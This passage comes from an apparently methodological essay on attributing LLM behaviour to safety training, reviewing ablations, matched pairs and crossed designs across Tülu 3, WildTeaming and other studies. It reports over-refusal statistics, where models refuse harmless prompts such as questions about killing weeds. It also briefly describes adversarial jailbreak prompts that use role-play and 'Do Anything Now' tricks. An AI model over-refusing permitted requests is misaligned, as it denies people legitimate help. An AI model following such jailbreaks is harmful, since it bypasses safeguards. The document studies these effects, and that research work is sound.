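All of these comparisons measure the effect of a whole stage. When a stage mixes safety data with other data, the change between its two checkpoints is the combined effect of both, just as the difference between the base and chat models is the combined effect of all post-training. If refusals rise by 30 points during SFT, the safety data may have raised them by 20 and the other data by 10. Or the safety data may have lowered them by 10, for example through helpful answers to harmless requests, while the other data raised them by 40. Testing the two released checkpoints more thoroughly can't distinguish between these cases, and developers usually don't release a checkpoint trained without the safety data.

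A stage comparison can still rule out some explanations. If a model already refuses certain requests before the first stage with any safety data, that data didn't create the refusals. If a behavior first appears in a stage without safety data, safety data isn't its immediate cause, although earlier safety training may have made the model more likely to learn it. Both conclusions require searching the data, because general instruction data often contains refusals, and *Chunky Post-Training* found that safety data can teach habits unrelated to harm.

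Comparing checkpoints is most informative when a developer puts the safety data in a separate final stage. The checkpoint before that stage is then the finished model without the safety step, and the change during the stage is the effect of adding it. If other stages follow, the change shows only the immediate effect, some of which may disappear before release. Even when the safety stage is last, part of the change may come from the additional fine-tuning itself rather than the safety examples. Training another copy of the earlier checkpoint for the same number of steps on harmless data would help separate the two.

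Comparing siblings' checkpoints can also show when a gap first appears. If two siblings share an SFT checkpoint, nothing before that point can explain a difference between them. If they have separate SFT stages and already differ after SFT, later reinforcement learning can't have created the gap, though it may have widened or narrowed it. If a stage mixes safety data with other data, researchers need to rerun it from the same checkpoint without the safety data to find out whether that data caused the gap.

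## What do matched pairs that differ in one safety step show?

A matched pair isolates the effect of a safety step, but there is more than one way to train the second model without that step. The developer can leave out the safety examples, replace them with other examples, or use a different kind of safety training, and each choice also changes something else about the training.

### Dropping, adding and replacing examples

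In every row of this table, the first model trains on general instruction data and safety examples.

| Training data of the second model | What the gap measures | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| The general data only | Everything the safety examples contribute | Dataset size and number of training steps |
| The general data and as many extra general examples | Safety examples compared with more ordinary training | Topics, and how much practice the model gets at being helpful |
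| The same prompts with other answers | The effect of the answers, such as refusals | Whatever the new answers teach |
| The general data and another kind of safety training | One safety method compared with another | Often several parts of the method at once |

Dropping safety examples from a finished recipe can produce the same two datasets as adding them to a plain one (the first row). The two methods differ in which version the developer tuned. A developer who drops examples has usually chosen the learning rate and data mix with the safety examples included, so the version without them may be slightly worse than it could be.

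Removing safety data also shortens training. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 8B for two passes through its SFT data in batches of 128, so the full mix of 939,344 prompts takes about 14,700 steps. Without the 110,983 safety and non-compliance prompts, it takes about 12,900. Training both versions for 14,700 steps would equalize the length, but the version without those prompts would then make more passes through its data.

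Replacing the safety examples with an equal number of others keeps the number of training steps the same, but the replacements also affect the model's behavior. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs and raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points. Task-style data mostly changed compliance by a few points, although the math dataset GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. A safety dataset could therefore look much more effective when compared with Alpaca-style examples than with math problems.

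Changing only the answers also keeps the topics the same. Fraser and colleagues did this for general data, using the starting model's own answers. Suitable substitutes are harder to find for harmful requests, because helpful answers would train the second model to comply. The gap between the two models would then be larger than the effect of the safety examples.

Researchers sometimes overlook the side effects of removing a training component, such as a smaller dataset. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes ablations that each remove one component of the training data, and attributes any difference to that component. This is correct if the amount of data counts as part of the component. It doesn't show that the content mattered, since removing the same number of other examples might have had some of the same effect.

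The choice of checkpoint can also make a pair less well matched. If a developer picks the best checkpoint of each version separately, the two versions may have trained for different lengths of time. *Safety for Whom?* avoids this when comparing dataset compositions by using the checkpoint after the fourth pass for every version.

### Adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment in adding a safety step. They knew of no open instruction dataset designed for safety, so they made one from 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from an Anthropic model. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, mostly refusals, and rewrote the questions as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide.

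They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA. The table shows the number of examples added and about how many training steps four passes take in batches of 128. It also shows a measure of general quality for LLaMA 7B, the percentage of 300 prompts on which ChatGPT preferred the model's answer to text-davinci-003's.

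| Safety examples added | Share of the data | Training steps | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 625 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 628 | 31.2% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 634 | 31.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 641 | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 656 | 30.8% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 672 | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 688 | 33.0% |

Fine-tuned without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand. Adding only 100 safety examples lowered harmfulness, which a grading model scored from 0 to 4, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered it substantially. General quality showed no downward trend. The other two models followed similar patterns.

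Longer training is an unlikely explanation. The first 100 examples add only about three steps, and the improvement had already begun by then. Adding 2,000 examples makes training 10% longer, but most of the additional steps consist of Alpaca data, which doesn't teach refusal. The actual lengths may differ from those in the table because Bianchi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, measured every 50 steps.

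The grading model is a weaker part of the experiment. Its training data overlapped with the questions behind the safety examples, and it rated answers to ordinary harmless instructions as harmful. Bianchi and colleagues trained a second version with 2,000 helpful examples to correct these ratings and found the same pattern. OpenAI's moderation service gave similar results, though it may be biased toward refusals written by an OpenAI model.

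Over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples. With 2,000 examples, LLaMA 7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as questions about killing weeds. With so few prompts, the standard error is about 7 points, so the exact rate is uncertain but clearly high. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

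In a replacement experiment, they also trained on the original questions instead of the rewritten instructions, keeping the topics and number of examples the same. Models trained on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on instructions, while a half-and-half mix worked about as well as instructions alone. So two siblings can have the same amount of safety data on the same subjects and still get different scores because the wording of one dataset is closer to the test.

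The version of the model trained without safety examples usually gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion on a hateful claim ("Do you think that..."), but it often complied when instructed to argue for the same claim. A test that used only opinion questions would therefore have shown little room for the safety examples to improve the model's behavior.

Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, another LLaMA fine-tune, which gave unsafe answers to 24 of 50 malicious instructions. They infer that its instruction data, from the Open Assistant project, contains some safety examples. That is plausible, but Guanaco also had a different system prompt and entirely different instruction data, so the difference between 24 and 44 is much weaker evidence than the comparison between doses.

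### Dropping the safety data from Tülu 3

Tülu 3's instruction mix is far larger and more varied than 20,000 Alpaca examples. Ai2 retrained the 8B version without the safety datasets and tested it on all 12 development measures.

| Measure | With safety data | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety average | 93.1 | 74.7 | +18.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.1 | 62.0 | +0.1 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 | 45.5 | +1.3 |
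| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 29.3 | 29.5 | −0.2 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 67.9 | 68.3 | −0.4 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 84.5 | +1.7 |
| Coding, stricter tests (HumanEval+) | 81.4 | 79.6 | +1.8 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 76.9 | −0.7 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 61.3 | 59.4 | +1.9 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 31.5 | 32.6 | −1.1 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.8 | 71.0 | +1.8 |
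| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |

The table supports Ai2's description of its safety data as generally "orthogonal" to its other data, since no measure besides safety moved by more than 2 points. The overall average fell from 60.1 to 58.0 without the safety data, but the safety score itself accounts for about 1.5 of those 2.1 points, and the other 11 measures together account for about 0.5. That 0.5 is slightly more than the 0.3-point range among five seeds of the 8B model, so the safety data may have helped other skills a little, or the model may have benefited from more data of any kind.

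Three other ablations offer a rough check on whether dataset size explains the 18-point drop. Ai2 retrained the model without its WildChat conversations (safety average 95.2), without its math data (93.5), and without synthetic prompts written for various personas (93.9). Each score was slightly higher than with the full mix. A smaller dataset doesn't generally lower Tülu 3's safety score, so the drop must come from losing the content of the safety examples.

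Refusals inherited from ChatGPT could explain why the model without safety datasets still scored 74.7. The WildChat run doesn't rule this out because it kept the safety datasets, which could easily have made up for any refusals lost with WildChat. To test this explanation, Ai2 would have to remove both WildChat and the safety datasets.

### Starting from a mix without refusals

In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at Ai2 and three universities removed every example with a refusal phrase from Tulu2Mix, an earlier Ai2 instruction dataset, before adding their own safety data. They did this because some of Tulu2Mix's answers to harmful requests began with a refusal and then complied. To the remaining 300,000 or so examples, they added 200,000 from their new safety dataset, WildJailbreak. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the combined data for two passes.

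WildJailbreak has four types of prompt. Harmful requests are either plain or adversarial, and the adversarial ones use role-play or other tricks to get around a model's refusals. Each form also has harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. The full version used 50,000 examples of each type, and other versions left some types out.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model fulfilled and the percentage of harmless prompts it refused. The plain requests come from HarmBench and XSTest, and the adversarial ones from a held-out part of WildJailbreak.

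| Training data | Plain harmful, fulfilled | Adversarial harmful, fulfilled | Plain harmless, refused | Adversarial harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu2Mix | 20.8 | 60.4 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Refusals removed | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| + older public safety data | 66.0 | 67.7 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| + all four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| + both harmful types | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
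| + both plain types | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| + both adversarial types | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| + plain harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| + adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

The first two rows show how much the choice of control matters. Adding WildJailbreak to the mix without refusals lowered compliance with plain harmful requests by 56 points, but the resulting model's compliance was only 18 points lower than that of a model trained on the original Tulu2Mix. The 18-point difference compares two safety datasets, because the refusals in Tulu2Mix already worked as one.

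Older safety data did much worse. Adding examples from three public datasets raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 59.1% to 66.0%. The test has 159 requests, so the difference is 11 answers and could easily be due to chance, but there was clearly no large improvement. The researchers suggest that two of the datasets were a poor fit for SFT because they were built for preference training, where the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one. On a separate test of "Do Anything Now" prompts, a well-known family of jailbreaks, the same data cut the attack success rate from 66.0% to 27.3%, probably because the third dataset consists of such prompts.

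WildJailbreak's effect also depended on the type of request. Training on plain prompts nearly eliminated compliance with plain harmful requests but left compliance with adversarial ones above 57%. Training on adversarial prompts mainly reduced adversarial compliance, though it also reduced plain compliance by 38 points. Bianchi and colleagues' experiment showed a milder version of the same pattern with questions and instructions.

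Going from 300,000 to 500,000 examples adds about two thirds more training steps, which is too many to ignore here, and half of the new examples are helpful answers. The full version scored 6.29 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 5.84 for the mix without refusals. All the other versions with added data also improved on this test, so more training explains the gain at least as well as anything specific to safety. More training can't explain the safety results, because the version with both plain types and the version with both adversarial types had almost opposite strengths with presumably the same amount of added data.

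### Why more safety data doesn't always mean more over-refusal

The WildTeaming results show that the amount of refusal data alone can't explain over-refusal, although Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that adding more increases it. The WildTeaming model whose safety training used only plain harmful requests was trained on about 50,000 refusals, 25 times the largest number in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. It refused 10.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while Bianchi and colleagues' model refused or hedged on more than half. Refusals also made up a larger share of the WildTeaming model's training data (about 14%, compared with 9%).

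The two studies differ in their base models, general data, graders and versions of XSTest, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The WildTeaming runs include a cleaner comparison. A model trained on adversarial harmful prompts alone refused 55% of adversarial harmless prompts. When the training data also included the matching harmless prompts, the model refused 3%, and its compliance with adversarial harmful requests rose by only 1.5 points.

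The relevant quantity is probably the share of similar-looking training prompts that end in refusal. If every elaborate role-play prompt in the data ends in a refusal, a model can reduce its loss by refusing all of them. Training pushes it to learn what makes a request harmful only if some similar prompts get helpful answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* gives this reason for adding short harmless requests to its safety mix. Without them, almost every short request in the safety data, such as "Write..." or "Explain...", would have ended in a refusal.

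*Safety for Whom?* reports a similar result for political requests. Adding paired examples from both sides of the refusal boundary lowered over-refusal near it by 48 points in a Qwen model and 53 in an R1 model. Correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points. But scores on XSTest changed little, so the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of prompt in the pairs.

The form of the refusals also matters. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied several published safety recipes to reasoning models in *ThinkSafe*. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3 8B, which its developer had already post-trained.

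| Additional safety training | Answers used for training | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.1% | 0.4% |
| DirectRefusal | Refusals with a fixed, minimal thinking section | 24.4% | 37.6% |
| STAR-1 | Reasoning about safety policies from a larger model | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| SafeChain | Reasoning and answers from DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 1.2% |
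| ThinkSafe | The model's own reasoning and answers, after an instruction to refuse harmful prompts | 9.1% | 1.2% |

DirectRefusal and STAR-1 reduced harmful answers by the same amount, but DirectRefusal caused over five times as much over-refusal. So two siblings that both had safety training can score equally on harmful requests and still have very different rates of over-refusal. These aren't strict matched pairs, because each recipe kept its original training settings. ThinkSafe also had an advantage on the harmfulness test, because Lee and colleagues used the same grading model, Llama Guard 3, both to filter its training data and to score the results.

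### An imperfect match in a multilingual study

Labels such as "0% safety" and "15% safety" can make models seem more closely matched than they are. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model on three datasets in six languages.

| Version | Safety examples | General examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% safety | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
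| 15% safety | 5,457 | 30,000 | 35,457 |
| 100% safety | 5,457 | 0 | 5,457 |

The 15% version has 5,457 more safety examples than the 0% version, but also half as many general ones. Aakanksha and colleagues trained each SFT model until it converged, so the number of steps wasn't fixed either. If the general data makes the model more willing to comply, as Alpaca often does, the 15% version will look safer partly because it was trained on less of that data. If the general data contains refusals, the bias goes the other way. Giving both versions the same 30,000 general examples would have removed this confound.

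In the study's main result, SFT followed by DPO with the 15% mix reduced harmful answers by 54.7%. The comparison is with the starting model, not the 0% version, so the reduction includes the effect of the general data, for which GPT-4 had also selected the preferred answers.

A better-matched comparison in the same study replaces one kind of safety example with another. Some harmful prompts were "global", meaning harmful anywhere, and others were "local", meaning harmful in a particular culture. After SFT and DPO on a 15% mix, the model trained on local prompts gave harmful answers to 8.0% of global test prompts, compared with 12.2% for the model trained on global prompts. The surprising advantage of local examples on global harms could be due to the random seed, since it is a gap of only 4 points between single runs. There is stronger evidence that both kinds of example reduced both kinds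 of harm, by 59% to 78% from the starting model.

The measured improvement also depended on who graded the answers. On 100 global and 100 local prompts in each language, SFT reduced harmful answers from 30.8% to 11.2% according to GPT-4, a drop of about 20 percentage points, and from 56.7% to 25.6% according to human annotators, a drop of about 31 points.

### Refusal training against safe-completion training

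Yuan and colleagues trained one model to refuse harmful requests and another with safe completion, which rewards helpfulness within safe limits. The two models had the same architecture, pretraining data and other post-training, in a setup similar to that of the reasoning model o4-mini.

They also compared the released models o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These models aren't siblings, because they differ in architecture, pretraining, post-training and general ability. But both pairs were tested with the same evaluation, so we can estimate how much of the gap between the released models could come from the change in safety training.

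For each of 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behavior, three to five people rated both answers for safety and chose the more helpful one, without knowing which model wrote which.

| Human judgment | Matched: refusal | Matched: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mean safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.513 | 2.573 | 2.461 | 2.589 |
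| Chosen as more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The mean ratings are the best basis for comparing the gaps, because Yuan and colleagues give their standard errors, which combine into an error for each gap:

matched pair: 2.573 − 2.513 = 0.060, with error √(0.0090² + 0.0082²) = 0.012

released pair: 2.589 − 2.461 = 0.128, with error √(0.0113² + 0.0095²) = 0.015

The released pair's gap is very likely larger than the matched pair's. The difference is 0.068, with a standard error of 0.019 and a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.11. Attributing the released pair's entire gap to safe completion would overstate the effect found in the matched pair by about a factor of two.

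The published errors are too small if they treat several ratings of one answer as independent. In the worst case, where five raters always agree, the errors should be √5 times as large, and the interval for the extra 0.068 would include zero. The published errors also leave out variation between training runs, which Yuan and colleagues don't report.

The extra 0.068 may arise because GPT-5 Thinking is safer for reasons unrelated to safe completion, or because safe completion works better in a more capable model. Yuan and colleagues favor the second explanation, but testing it would require a version of GPT-5 Thinking with refusal training.

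How much of the gap between the released models reappears in the matched pair depends on the measure. Nearly all of the helpfulness gap does, with the safe-completion model leading by 23 percentage points in the matched pair and 24 in the released pair. On clearly malicious prompts, OpenAI's automatic grader, which scored answers to about 9,000 prompts in all, rated GPT-5 Thinking 10 points safer than o3 but the matched models about equally safe. On dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, part of the 9-point safety gap reappears, since safe completion improved safety in the matched pair too. The matched pair therefore doesn't support the conclusion, which the released models alone might suggest, that safe completion is better at stopping malicious users.

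None of these numbers show how much either method improves on no safety training. Let Y(refusal), Y(safe) and Y(none) be the safety scores of three otherwise identical models. Then

Y(safe) − Y(refusal) = [Y(safe) − Y(none)] − [Y(refusal) − Y(none)]

The two models differ by 0.03 in the share of answers rated safe, but how much each safety method adds is unknown. If a model without safety training would score 0.50, the methods add 0.40 and 0.37, but if it would score 0.85, they add 0.05 and 0.02. OpenAI would have to train that third model to tell these cases apart.

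The matched pair also can't show whether the new SFT examples or the new reward made the answers more helpful, because the two changed together.

### Which effects recur across recipes

Well-made safety examples reliably reduce compliance with harmful requests that resemble them. This happened with a few hundred examples and with 200,000, in models from 2023 to 2026. The first examples usually have the largest effect. In the WildTeaming experiments, adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones considerably improved the combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but raising that score to 95% took up to 60,000 safety examples.

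More safety data may still be useful after the refusal rate levels off. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports experiments on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with different shares of safety examples. As the share rose, the models' resistance to losing their safety behavior in later fine-tuning improved faster than their immediate safety scores, which stopped improving at very high shares. Two siblings could therefore refuse equally often when released but behave very differently after further fine-tuning.

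Safety training usually weakens other abilities only slightly when safety examples are a modest part of a large instruction mix, as in Tülu 3. But *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* found that general answer quality gradually fell as the share of safety examples rose. For reasoning models, the source of the answers can matter more than the amount. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on safety data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, its average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with 0.5 points when they trained it on safety data it had written itself.

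Over-refusal, protection against unfamiliar wording, and the effect of including reasoning in refusals all depend heavily on the recipe. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals in ThinkSafe's data and kept the rest, the combined rate of harmful answers and over-refusals rose from 29.5% to 44.4% in a 7B DeepSeek model but fell from 29.6% to 27.0% in Qwen3 0.6B.

The training method can matter as much as the data. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes training image-processing models to decline questions the image can't answer, which is a trained refusal, though not a safety behavior. SFT raised refusals to at least 84% in all three models tested. With DPO, one model refused only 31% of the time.

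Training on safety data can even make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues report in *DataRx* that randomly mixing safety data into task-specific fine-tuning gave highly inconsistent results. One safety dataset, SafeChain, raised Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, from 4.5% to 39.0%. A "safety" label on a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the dataset made a model safer. If one sibling trained on such a dataset and refuses more often than the other, the extra refusals may still have another cause.

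## Does the same training have the same effect on another base model?

A matched pair measures the effect of a safety step on one base model. For example, safety data added 18 points to Tülu 3's safety average, but that result is for Llama 3.1 8B. Someone trying to explain a gap between two siblings built on Qwen or Gemma would need to know whether the same data has a similar effect on that base model.

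### Crossing two bases with two datasets

In a crossed design, two base models each go through both versions of the training, which produces four kinds of model. Let Ȳ(b, s) be the average score over seeds for base b with the safety step (s = 1) or without it (s = 0), with everything else fixed. For two bases P and Q, the interaction between the base and the safety step is

[Ȳ(P, 1) − Ȳ(P, 0)] − [Ȳ(Q, 1) − Ȳ(Q, 0)]

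This is the effect of the safety step on P minus its effect on Q. Rearranging the four terms gives the gap between the bases with the safety step minus the gap without it. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines the interaction of any two factors in the same way.

Suppose the four versions refuse these shares of a set of harmful requests (the numbers are invented):

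| Base | Without safety step | With safety step | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 70% | +50 |
| Q | 50% | 75% | +25 |

The interaction is 25 points. The average effect of 37.5 points is wrong for both bases, so a paper that reports only the average would mislead anyone working with either one. Some researchers halve the interaction and would report 12.5 points for the same data. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) sets out this convention.

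Measuring an interaction, the difference between the training's effects on two base models, takes more runs because it combines the random variation of four averages. With n training runs per version and a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the standard error is 2σ/√n for the interaction and σ√(2/n) for the effect on one base. If σ is 3 points and n is 3, the 95% margins are 6.8 and 4.8 points. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the effect on one base takes twice as many runs per version, and four times as many in total because there are four versions instead of two.

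### How a ceiling can create an interaction

Base P had 80 points of room to improve and base Q only 50, so part of the 25-point interaction may come from the 100% ceiling. One way to adjust for this is to compare log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. The safety step raised P's log-odds by 2.23. The same increase would take Q from 50% to 90%, a gain of 40 points. By this measure, the ceiling explains about 10 of the 25 points, and the other 15 are a real difference in how the bases responded.

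But one could also assume that the safety step turns a fixed share of non-refusals into refusals. On P it converted 50 of 80, or 62.5%. The same share would take Q to 81%, a gain of 31 points, and the ceiling would explain 19 of the 25 points. We can't tell from the four refusal rates which assumption is better, so a paper should publish all four and not just the interaction.

*Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) calls an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects additive. No change of scale can remove an effect reversal. One of the paper's examples is a hormone therapy associated with more endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and less in obese women. A safety step that lowers over-refusal on one base model and raises it on another would also be an effect reversal.

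### The same refusal data on five models

This kind of reversal does occur. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) fine-tuned five models on Arabic data with varying proportions of helpful answers and refusals. The table shows the results for the mix with 80% helpful answers. The test has 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, all written by people.

| Starting model | Harmless refused, before | After | Harmful refused, before | After |
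|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% | 25.8% | 86.2% | 94.7% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% | 13.3% | 74.7% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% | 32.4% | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% | 27.8% | 69.9% | 95.8% |

On harmful prompts, the training raised ALLaM's refusal rate by 8 points and Qwen2.5 7B's by 26, but the two ended within about a point of each other. Four of the five models finished near 95%, so most of the difference in their gains comes from their starting rates. This would be expected if the training data largely determines the final refusal rate.

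Over-refusal of harmless prompts rose by 24 points in Llama and fell by 16 in Fanar, so the two effects differed by 40 points. Fanar started with by far the most over-refusal, and the helpful answers in the training mix may have corrected it. The difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. In four more runs per model, with the training files arranged differently, Llama ended between 32% and 37% and Fanar between 9% and 15%. ALLaM ended between 12% and 23% in its four extra runs, so it is unclear whether training raised or lowered its over-refusal.

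The same DPO recipe also had opposite effects on over-refusal in two of the models, raising Llama's rate from 22.0% to 31.3% and lowering Qwen2.5 7B's from 18.6% to 13.7%.

This isn't a strict crossed design, because all five starting models had already gone through post-training, including whatever safety training their developers used, and Zbib and colleagues did not fully equalize the amount of training. The reversal shows that the same data can have opposite effects on two starting models, but it doesn't show that their pretraining is the reason.

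### Swapping instruction data between OLMo and T5

Itzhak and colleagues did start from pretrained models, in a method they call cross-tuning. They took OLMo 7B and Google's older T5 11B, and the instruction datasets other developers had used to fine-tune them, Tülu 2 and Flan respectively. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three seeds, producing 12 models. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tülu 2.

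The test covers 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. For most, the model answers a neutral question and a version designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the second version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget, which might pull its answer upward. The difference between the two answers is converted to a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the human tendency. Thirty of the biases have 1,000 test cases each.

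The bases mattered much more than the datasets for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. These are the average scores on logically valid arguments:

| Base | Trained on Tülu 2 | Trained on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the dataset moved the score by 0.02 or 0.03, while changing the base model moved it by about 0.3. The interaction was only 0.05. Other biases look different. For negativity bias, both base models scored about −0.2 after Tülu 2 and above zero after Flan, so the dataset seems to matter more there. But the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 0.42 for that bias, so three seeds are too few to establish the pattern.

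To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which grouping of the points was tighter. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each model, let p be its average distance to the others in its group and q its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

(q − p) / max(p, q)

A value near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a value near 0 means they overlap. The table gives the average over all models. The middle column uses about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, and the last column is for a separate set of models discussed below.

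| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, bias scores | OLMo and T5, scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base gives tighter clusters than grouping them by instruction data in every column. Itzhak and colleagues shuffled the labels 100 times to test this. For OLMo and T5, the grouping by base beat at least 95% of the shuffles with both kinds of score, while the grouping by instruction data did so only with the scenario scores. An algorithm given neither label split the models by base, with two exceptions.

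The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The evidence that the base matters more than the instruction data is convincing, but the groups overlap a lot. Two models with the same base were on average 11% closer in their bias scores than two with different bases, and two with the same instruction data were 4% closer than two with different data. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the effect of the base may not be due to pretraining alone.

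Clustering also doesn't measure interactions, because it only compares the overall influence of the two factors. The published averages allow a rough check. If replacing Tülu 2 with Flan had the same effect on both bases, the changes in the 32 scores should correlate between OLMo and T5, but the correlation is only about 0.06. This could mean that the effect of the data depends heavily on the base. However, the changes in T5 are hardly larger than the variation between seeds, which could easily hide a real relationship.

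### Did LoRA hold the models too close to their bases?

Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA instead of training all the weights. If this limits how far fine-tuning can move a model, the base would look more important than the data. To reduce this risk, they tried high LoRA ranks (64 to 512) and required each base, when trained on its own dataset, to improve at least 85% as much on the knowledge test MMLU as the original fine-tuned model had.

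That check covers knowledge but not biases. On valid arguments, the original fully fine-tuned T5 had a belief bias of 0.50, compared with 0.10 for the LoRA version trained on Flan. Their status quo bias scores were 0.86 and 0.19. The smaller Flan dataset may explain part of the difference, but the original training changed some biases much more than the LoRA runs did. Across all biases, the LoRA averages correlated with the original models' scores at 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo.

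The Llama 2 and Mistral models in the last column of the table answer the objection better. Other teams had released these six fully fine-tuned models, three on each base, trained on either Tülu 2 or ShareGPT. The models again grouped by base and hardly at all by instruction data, so LoRA isn't necessary for the result. But with only six models, there are ten ways to split them into two groups of three, so even if the split by base fit best, chance alone would produce that one time in ten. The models also come from different teams with different training recipes.

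A much larger crossed design also suggests that LoRA isn't a major problem. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and analyzed ten bases crossed with ten datasets. They mapped 757 of the models by the probabilities each assigned to a shared set of texts. The models clustered almost perfectly by base and only weakly by training data, and LoRA and full fine-tuning put models in nearly the same places. But most runs used only 1,000 examples, so full fine-tuning had little opportunity to move models further than LoRA did.

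### Why refusals may depend less on the base

Safety data consists of examples of the behavior that the safety test measures, so it should override the base model's tendencies more easily than Tülu 2 or Flan, which were not built to change how a model responds to an anchor or a sunk cost. The results in Arabic fit this expectation, since four models with different starting points ended with almost the same refusal rate on harmful prompts.

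The details of refusal also depend strongly on the data. In the 150-model seed study, new safety data had a larger effect than a new pretraining run on which prompts a model failed. A finding that cognitive biases come mostly from the base model therefore can't support the claim that a gap in refusals comes from the base. Over-refusal may be an intermediate case, because training data rarely covers every kind of harmless request that might look suspicious, and the base has more influence on how the model generalizes to requests the data doesn't cover.

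### Branches that differ only at the end of pretraining

OLMo and T5 differ in almost everything, whereas *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compares bases that share about 99% of their pretraining. The six bases are branches of one OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, taken after 49 billion tokens. Each branch was trained on another 500 million tokens from a single source: educational web text, differently filtered web text, writing about norms and AI behavior, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text describes harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

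Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some safety data, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. UltraFeedback isn't safety data, and in this experiment DPO weakened refusals in all the branches. For branch c, Lu and colleagues define erosion as the refusal rate lost during this stage, and protection as the erosion avoided compared with the web branch:

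E(c) = R(c, after SFT) − R(c, after DPO)

P(c) = E(web) − E(c)

Protection is the interaction between branch and DPO in the crossed design. The table gives averages over three seeds for the web and safety branches, with standard deviations for protection. Lu and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

| Harmful requests from | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Protection |
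|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
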